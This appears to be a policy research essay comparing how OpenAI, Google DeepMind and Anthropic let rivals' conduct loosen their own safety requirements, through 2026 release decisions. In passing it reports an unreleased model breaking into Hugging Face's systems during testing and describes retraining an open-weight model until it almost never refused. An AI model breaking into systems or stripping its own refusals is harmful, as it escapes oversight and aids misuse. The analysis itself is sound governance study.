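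OpenAI must be more protective than the developer that triggered the clause. It would fail this condition if testers showed that attackers got past its safeguards as easily as that developer's. The comparison is less clear if one company has better filters and the other has better security against theft, because OpenAI does not say how to combine them. If the developer that triggered the clause is careless, OpenAI could meet the condition and still be less protective than a more careful rival.

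A company can increase the overall risk by weakening its safeguards, even if they remain stronger than a rival's. Suppose 100 people want to misuse OpenAI's model, and its safeguards stop 90% of them. The 90 who are stopped then try an equally capable rival model, whose safeguards stop 30%. Ten people get help from OpenAI's model and 63 from the rival's, or 73 in all. If OpenAI weakens its safeguards until they stop only 40%, 60 people get help from its model and 28 from the rival's. The total rises to 88, about a fifth more.

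If the rival had no safeguards, all 100 people would get help whatever OpenAI did. OpenAI could then weaken its own safeguards almost to nothing and still meet both conditions. The promise to stay ahead of the rival therefore protects people least when the rival's safeguards are weakest, which is why OpenAI also needs the condition on overall risk.

### Who decides

OpenAI does not name a special judge for these conditions, so its usual procedure would apply. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision and may accept any remaining risk. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

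The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion, but it doesn't have to. So the people who decide whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards work for that rival's competitor, and the board is the only check on them that OpenAI guarantees. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed the whole policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* and concluded that it commits OpenAI to no particular practice for reducing risk. The chief executive's power to accept any residual risk supports that conclusion, since that power would exist even without the competitor clause.

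### A comparison without the conditions

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it considers how capable the model is, how someone could cause harm with it, how well the safeguards work, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To assess that baseline, the group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

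OpenAI lists the baseline among the grounds for its ordinary decisions, so the baseline can matter even when the company does not invoke the clause. The group could find modest safeguards sufficient because a rival already offers a similar model, without OpenAI formally lowering any requirement. OpenAI would then need only public evidence, not rigorous confirmation, and would not have to stay more protective than the rival.

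Outsiders might still find out if OpenAI had relied on a rival's model, because the company promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments. It may redact or summarise that reasoning to protect intellectual property or safety.

Neither route changes whether a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's baseline for biological and chemical weapons is fixed, so a model that reaches the High threshold stays there even if many rivals' models reach it too. A rival's model can only affect how much protection OpenAI thinks its own model needs.

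### Reactions and the case for the clause

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI announced it, and asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for a response. Critics had reason to worry about how such clauses would interact, because Anthropic's footnote was still in force and did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than any other developer. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards to just above those of a careless developer, Anthropic could have cited either OpenAI or that developer as grounds for setting its own safeguards lower still.

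Zvi Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the 2023 version with reservations, reviewed the new one in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He objected that the new framework also no longer covered the danger of a model manipulating people on a large scale. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society had to deal with much of the problem, but Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He also put the argument to OpenAI's own o3 model and got back a recommendation that the company at least keep studying the risk under the framework.

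This change shows that a company may have little need for a competitor clause. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not deploy a model that it still rated "high" for persuasion after applying safeguards. It removed that limit by redefining what the framework covered, without having to show that a rival had acted first or that the overall risk would stay the same.

One argument for the clause is that executives will want to rewrite a rule that seems pointless. Once a rival has released a model without safeguards, OpenAI's strict filters may save few people while still blocking vaccine researchers and computer security workers who need help with the filtered subjects. OpenAI expects some of the greatest benefits of AI to come from the very abilities it tracks. It also stated its conditions beforehand, so outsiders can hold it to them in a situation where it might otherwise have improvised.

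The requirement to remain more protective also prevents one kind of spiral, in which two companies keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose only two companies build frontier models, and both adopt OpenAI's clause. If the first lowers its safeguards, they must still be stronger than the second's, so the second cannot truthfully claim that the first is less protective and lower its own in response. A company can use the clause only when another developer has weaker safeguards. But a single developer that cares nothing for safety could lead every company that uses the clause to lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level.

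### The rewrite of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and the company had found signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models and had promised to halt development of such a model until it did.

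OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by early December, so the competitor clause seems to remain in place. In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and referred readers to the April 2025 framework for the definition. In May, OpenAI had published a separate document explaining how its practices met new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, so it did not replace the framework.

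In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI called that an aspiration and admitted that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The company was working on a framework to codify the practice. A safety case of this kind concerns what the model itself might do, so a rival's weak safeguards would be poor evidence in it.

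It has also become less clear who would do the analysis that the clause requires. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied this. It said that its research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides agree that different senior staff are responsible for different dangers. This arrangement could suit a clause that applies to one capability area at a time, but someone would still have to judge the effect on overall risk.

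### Google DeepMind's acceptance test

Google DeepMind gradually added competitors' behavior to its framework. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the company observed that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. This was a reason to want common rules, but it did not by itself allow the company to lower its own safeguards.

Google DeepMind had drawn practical conclusions by version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025. That version contains two comparisons with other developers:

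- **Deployment:** when the company judges whether a model that could help attackers is safe enough to release, it may consider what other public models can do and what safeguards they have. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it expects the marginal risk of its own release to be low.
- **Security:** it may judge its protection of a model's weights adequate if this matches or exceeds the protection that other developers give to similar models, even if it falls short of the level the company recommends.

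Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, contains both, so the comparisons were not new that spring. Google DeepMind did change the rules around them:

| Subject | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for accepting a model that could be misused | Listed as examples | Listed as conditions |
| Required result for deployment safeguards | Risk at an "appropriate level proportionate to the risk" | Residual risk at an "acceptable level" |
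| Models covered by the comparison of deployment safeguards | Those that could add to severe harm | Also those that could help with weapons attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Recommended security for the main misuse thresholds | Level 2 on RAND's scale | Level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government |

Most of these changes made the framework stricter. Google DeepMind removed the words "for example" from the acceptance conditions. Those words had left it free to accept a model on grounds it had not listed. But it kept the comparisons in the conditions and still described its judgments as partly subjective.

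The deployment comparison is an ordinary part of Google DeepMind's test because the test measures whether a release would increase the likelihood of harm by an acceptable amount. Reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how widely the company will offer the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what else is available. A dangerous rival model is further evidence that the increase would be small. It makes the company's requirement easier to meet without changing it, and nobody has to declare an unusual situation.

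OpenAI may lower a requirement after a specified event, and the public should learn of it if OpenAI does so. Google DeepMind could justify every release by comparing its model with a rival's, and it has not promised to tell the public when that comparison is decisive. It leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not identify.

Treating the comparison as evidence also has an advantage. If every rival improved its safeguards, Google DeepMind's reviewers would lose a reason to accept weaker ones in their next assessment, whereas OpenAI did not promise to reverse an adjustment when the rival improves. The advantage is less clear for a model that Google DeepMind has already released. The company may update its assessment after release, for example after news of incidents, but it does not say that it will reassess a model because a rival's has become safer.

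Google DeepMind also does not require its safeguards to be better than the rival's. It gives the example of a public model at the same capability threshold with less effective safeguards, and concludes that releasing its own model would then be less likely to add much risk. The example is sensible, but it does not set a minimum. The reviewers could also give some weight to a rival model with equally good safeguards, provided they judged the remaining risk acceptable overall.

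The comparison can form part of a safety case. Google DeepMind defines a safety case as an assessable argument that severe risks from a model have been reduced to an acceptable level. For misuse, it lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the considerations that could support this argument. A safety case that meets this definition could therefore rest partly on how little other developers do to prevent misuse. Readers would have to examine the argument to see whether it would still hold if those developers withdrew their models.

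### Where Google DeepMind leaves the comparison out

Google DeepMind has separate rules for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Its reviewers again consider the effectiveness of the safeguards, the scale of the deployment and past incidents, but they consider the model's own propensity to misbehave instead of other companies' models. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 both omit the comparison with competitors from this test.

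The omission makes sense because part of the danger here comes from the model itself, and substitution does not apply to that part. The test also covers high-risk use by the company's own staff, for which what the public can get elsewhere matters little. Anthropic's 2024 footnote did not make this distinction.

Google DeepMind still compares its security for these models with that of other developers. It recommends security at level 4 on RAND's scale for a model that could fully automate the work of any of its teams of AI researchers, and warns that theft could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against the systems a thief built with it. But the acceptance test allows the company to use less security than it recommends if that level matches what other developers use for similar models. The company also insists that the whole field must adopt level 4, because it thinks this protection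 does little good if only one developer has it.

A company that matches a rival's security still adds some risk. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 19%. If the second company made its own model impossible to steal, the chance would fall to 10%. Its protection would make little difference only if the other company's weights were almost certain to be stolen or had already been published. Google DeepMind recognises something like the second case when it says that higher security has limited benefit for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker protection. But the rule about matching other developers is broader, and two companies could each cite the other's poor security to justify their own.

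### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta introduced the comparison earlier in the risk assessment. Under its 2025 framework, it considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a harm, so other available tools could affect whether the model counted as dangerous at all. OpenAI says Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

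OpenAI excludes other frontier models from that comparison. If a developer included them, the word "uniquely" could defeat the purpose of a threshold. The first model able to help a novice make a particular weapon would uniquely enable that harm, but only until a second model could do the same. Each developer could then conclude that its own model had not reached the threshold, and would not have to ask whether its safeguards were good enough.

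## 2026: Anthropic replaces its unilateral commitment

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each explained how a careless rival could make their own requirements easier to meet. Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It now promised to hold back dangerous models only if it had a clear lead or its rivals were careful too.

Before then, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described Anthropic's policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The only exception was the October 2024 footnote, which let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a rival behaved badly enough. Anthropic has revised the new policy four times since adopting it. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and still appeared to be the latest in early December.

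### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on many developers, so one that pauses alone reduces only its own share and may leave the least careful developers to set the pace of development.

This is an argument against promising to pause in every case, but it doesn't show that pausing unilaterally would usually be a mistake. It also doesn't fully explain why Anthropic needed a new policy, because the 2024 footnote already covered the case of a rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

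When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic blamed a combination of other difficulties. Its tests had not shown clearly whether models had passed the thresholds, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could publish the evidence and persuade other companies and governments to join it in acting, but the evidence was ambiguous and persuaded few people. Anthropic could have defined the strictest safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

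The old rules were also about to become more demanding. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was getting harder to rule out. If a model crossed that threshold, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic dropped this requirement two weeks later. Staff were already discussing something similar in January 2025, according to Drake Thomas, an employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, so the change was not improvised, though its timing looks convenient. Anthropic also published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage,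 although the model had not crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic plans to do alone

For each capability threshold, Anthropic now distinguishes the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do from those it thinks every frontier developer would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low.

| AI that can ... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
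|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing filters, access limits and security | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop new weapons | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security near level 4 on RAND's scale |
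| Commit sabotage in a high-stakes setting | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Make a strong argument that models will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment, pursue ambitious security research and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed attackers nor insiders, up to the chief executive, would get significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

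The recommendations resemble a demand for a safety case, since the developer has to make a strong argument about its own systems. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to meet its recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. Anthropic warns that automated research could make all the other threats develop very quickly, yet in this area it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk.

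The recommended level of security also depends partly on other developers. Anthropic would base it on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it calls ambitious but achievable and does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence that Anthropic works towards its non-binding goals. But the company picked a goal it thought it could reach and judged its own success, so the result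 is weak evidence of whether its safeguards are strong enough.

### Three scenarios involving competitors

In Appendix A of the policy, Anthropic lists three scenarios in which its competitors' position or conduct creates duties for it. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed progress further. For example, if better methods and more computing power normally multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

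Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In version 3.4, it explained that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The scenarios are now closer to practical use because Anthropic announced in a November securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

**Anthropic in the lead.** This scenario applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Suppose it is eight months ahead, counts any lead above two months as significant, and needs a year to build adequate safeguards. If its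 rivals keep up their pace, it must wait six months and can then go ahead with the safeguards half finished. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model similarly takes only the precautions its lead allows.

**Competitors have strong safety measures.** If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay until it can. This duty does not apply if even one competitor is careless. With five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 33%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each.

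The **general upleveling** commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better measure against one of the risks Anthropic prioritises, and Anthropic could adopt that measure at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily have to delay anything. The commitment holds even if a competitor is careless, and it is not limited to highly capable models. Williams and Freund would like other companies to copy it.

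### When rivals are close and careless

None of these scenarios requires Anthropic to delay when a poorly safeguarded rival is close behind, because Anthropic would lack a clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful.

The same gap appears when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it had grounds for thinking a rival careless, so the stricter duty remained when it knew nothing. The new policy requires Anthropic to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful, so without that evidence it has no duty to match them. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal, in which Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it might lower if rivals did not match it, and now starts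 from a lower level that it raises if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The two scenarios that can require a delay can also fail to cover weapons risks. A model might help a well-funded team create a new pathogen without being able to automate AI research. It would not count as highly capable, so neither scenario would apply, even if every rival had better protections.

In these situations, Anthropic must still carry out its own plans, including the filters against biological weapons. If a marginal-risk argument played a major role in its decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report containing that argument. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it saw fit, and the company now writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause even where no scenario requires one. But every company is already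 free to pause, so stating this adds no constraint. In a second post, Mowshowitz called flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

### The case for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. Futurism reports that he saw little sense in making "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz also quotes him objecting to stopping if others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem".

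A pause would prevent no harm directly if Anthropic's marginal risk were zero, but zero marginal risk is plausible only for misuse, because substitution does not apply to loss of control. Anthropic also did not make Kaplan's condition a general requirement for going ahead when no scenario applies.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. This supports Anthropic's view of the problem but also suggests an alternative to racing. If two companies would each slow down provided the other did, they have a reason to seek an agreement.

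Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0. In 2024 he had promoted if-then commitments and suggested that they could include an escape clause for when a developer not bound by them was close to building a more capable model. One of his arguments for the new policy was that staff could describe risk more candidly under it. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason to avoid that finding.

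Karnofsky also thought nobody knew enough to choose binding commitments well in advance. He could imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but doubted he could define them reliably. He expected that, in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They considered three options. Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency, which they thought was the best option. They particularly valued the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

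Anthropic could also have kept its promise and tightened the escape clause, for example by adding OpenAI's requirements to confirm a rival's conduct and stay more protective than that rival. The company still has an incentive to understate marginal risk, because it can use marginal risk to justify going ahead. Williams and Freund themselves thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

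### "Bound to the mast"

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to what Anthropic's employees had told them about the old one. Oliver Habryka, a prominent member of the AI safety community, recalls employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. When someone called the first version unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, publicly rebuked them, saying that the conditions were "very clear" and quoting the policy's promise to pause.

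After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz, who reproduces much of the exchange, found this hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the original comments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, and its 2024 footnote mentioned competitors. But people who had heard employees describe the policy as a binding promise had little reason to check the footnote.

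Drake Thomas accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that many employees, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He still considered version 3.0 an improvement and wished more people would criticise its substance.

Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic should not pause merely because it had once said it would, and he welcomed its honesty in announcing the change before it needed to break the promise. But he complained that people had relied on the promise, and that Anthropic had made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He wanted the company to stop using the word "commitment" for plans it could abandon. This objection also applies to Appendix A, because a rival deciding whether to invest in safety has to judge whether Anthropic would match it.

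He also wrote that Anthropic was now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first unless other companies had committed not to. This is a fair description of the policy when careless rivals are close behind, but it is too strong when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, because Anthropic would then have to delay until it could make its safety argument.

Chris Painter of METR approved of the risk reports and roadmap but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a threshold that stops development, danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm.

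The loss of trust was still visible in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The signatories accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the promise to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. By 24 November the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures, which shows that distrust of the company was widespread but not whether a lone pause would have made the world safer.

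### Does a careful developer at the frontier lower the total risk?

Anthropic's reasoning depends on the claim that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier than without one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how such a company is supposed to create a "Race to the Top" by publishing safety techniques that others can adopt, attracting talented people through responsible practices that rivals then copy, and helping the public understand the risks. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in those practices.

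He also concedes that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. A careful developer therefore reduces risk only if the improvement in its rivals' behaviour outweighs the risk it adds and the extra haste it causes.

The improvement need not be large. In the earlier example, four developers with an independent 2% chance each of losing control of a model had a 7.8% chance of at least one failure. If a fifth developer with a 1% chance joins them and has no effect on the others, the combined chance rises to 8.7%. To cancel out its own risk, the fifth developer must reduce each rival's chance from 2% to about 1.75%. But if the extra competition raises each rival's chance to 2.2%, the combined chance becomes 9.4%. Whether the careful developer helps therefore depends on small changes in rivals' conduct, which outsiders would struggle to measure.

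The best evidence for Anthropic's influence is that other companies have followed it. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks after it did, and that some companies added filters like its own against biological weapons. Williams and Freund note that such frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But METR and the British government were promoting the same idea, so rivals might have adopted it anyway. A researcher could test Anthropic's influence by checking whether rivals adopted the safety practices it introduced sooner than equally useful ones introduced by others. Testimony from the people who decided whether to adopt those practices would also be better evidence than Amodei's account of his recruits.

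Rivals can also copy weaker promises. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic's 2024 footnote, although the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced it. Williams and Freund worry that companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing comparable risk reports.

Anthropic credits its framework with pushing it to develop better filters, but it did that work under the old rules, when failure to meet a requirement could have meant a delay. This success supports binding requirements more than the new policy's voluntary goals. Anthropic responds that those safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, and that stricter ones may not.

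Amodei writes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. This weakens the case against pausing, because a company that paused and fell to second or third place would keep some of its influence. To show that pausing unilaterally is dangerous, Anthropic would need evidence that influence falls sharply as a company loses its lead, or that its rivals would use the lead recklessly. To show that its presence helps overall, it would also need to estimate how much sooner rivals reach dangerous abilities because Anthropic reached them first. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and Nolan reports that some blame it for pushing the industry closer to AI that builds more capable AI.

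On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

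The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down even when no promise forces it to. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and lost something important by doing so. Six weeks may not be long enough to count, and the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news. The rise is weak evidence about the cost of a pause because investors were also reacting to other news, but it gives no sign that they expected serious damage. Better evidence will come from whether rivals train stronger models in the meantime, win over Anthropic's customers and staff, or delay their own training to match.

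### The three companies' rules compared

The current policies differ in what a rival has to do before it affects a company's safeguards, and in how much the public would learn about it.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | No special event; reviewers may compare the model with rivals' models in an ordinary assessment | No special event before it departs from its industry-wide recommendations; a clear lead or careful rivals can trigger stricter duties |
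| **What may change** | The safeguards OpenAI requires in the same capability area | How much protection reviewers accept as adequate against misuse or theft | Whether Anthropic must delay or strengthen its safeguards; its own plans apply whatever rivals do |
| **Conditions** | OpenAI rigorously confirms the facts, does not meaningfully increase overall risk and stays more protective than the rival | For misuse, the residual risk is acceptable; for security, protection may match that of other developers with similar models | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence of rivals' safety measures, before the stricter duties apply |
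| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | An unidentified "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| **What becomes public** | An acknowledgment that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards, and information to show that it remains more protective | No promise to disclose when a comparison with rivals was decisive | A redacted risk report every three to six months, which must explain any reliance on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high |

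## 2025 to 2026: release decisions that tested the argument

Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed reasons for several decisions about possibly dangerous models. They have mostly cited their own models' capabilities and safeguards. The clearest exception is gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI justified partly by comparing it with models people could already download.

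### OpenAI's gpt-oss

Before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to measure the most dangerous version that anyone could make by retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could train the model further but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They did this further training themselves, using OpenAI's own methods.

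The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, using extra problems and a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

Wallace and colleagues first compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It also scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and none of the models could break into the simulated networks without hints. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. The comparison with o3 supports an absolute argument, because if o3 is below a fixed threshold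 and gpt-oss is no more capable overall, then gpt-oss is probably below it too.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and it was generally the best at biology. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. But Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival models, so they probably overstated the gap between the most dangerous versions of each. When they tested gpt-oss without a browser, as they had tested the rivals, some other open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. They concluded that gpt-oss posed "a minimal marginal risk over existing open-weight models".

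This comparison counted for more than it had in OpenAI's earlier releases, because the company could do little about misuse once the weights were public. That could equally justify a stricter limit on the model's own risk, since nobody can undo a mistake. Still, substitution is more plausible between open models than between most others, because an attacker can strip the safeguards from either one and neither developer can ban the attacker's account.

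However, test scores don't show what attackers would do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that models with similar scores might differ in how easy they were to run or retrain, or in how often they hallucinated. If gpt-oss was much easier to use than other models, it could have added more risk than its scores suggested.

OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training, a safeguard that an attacker could not simply switch off. This also seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities that OpenAI had trained without the reduction. The case for release therefore depended mainly on gpt-oss's limited ability and on the comparison with other open models.

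Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings "contributed to our decision" to release the model, so OpenAI relied on both kinds of argument. They also warned against using marginal risk alone, because a series of open releases could reach the High or Critical threshold even if no single release raised risk by much. Unlike a rule that allows any small increase, a fixed threshold can stop such a series.

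### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a harder decision a year later, when it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

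OpenAI had also been responding to the break-in at Hugging Face. It disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from these measures, and estimated that monitoring alone took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitored.

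On 1 September, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical. OpenAI's experts had asked Astra to attack a widely used browser without human guidance. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, up from 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's result to try to avoid the Critical requirements, but it chose the stricter rating.

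It released Astra two days later, on the ground that its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI had announced on 1 September that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". In the overview and risk assessment of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company did not argue that rivals already offered the same abilities. It described layers of protection:

- It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.
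- Filters block harmful answers that the model would otherwise give.
- Monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself and can stop its work.
- OpenAI reserves the most advanced hacking functions for vetted defenders.

The limits on access made a large difference to Astra's results. With the standard safeguards, it completed 2.4% of tasks that required proving a security flaw was exploitable, compared with 92% in Daybreak Blue, the programme for vetted defenders.

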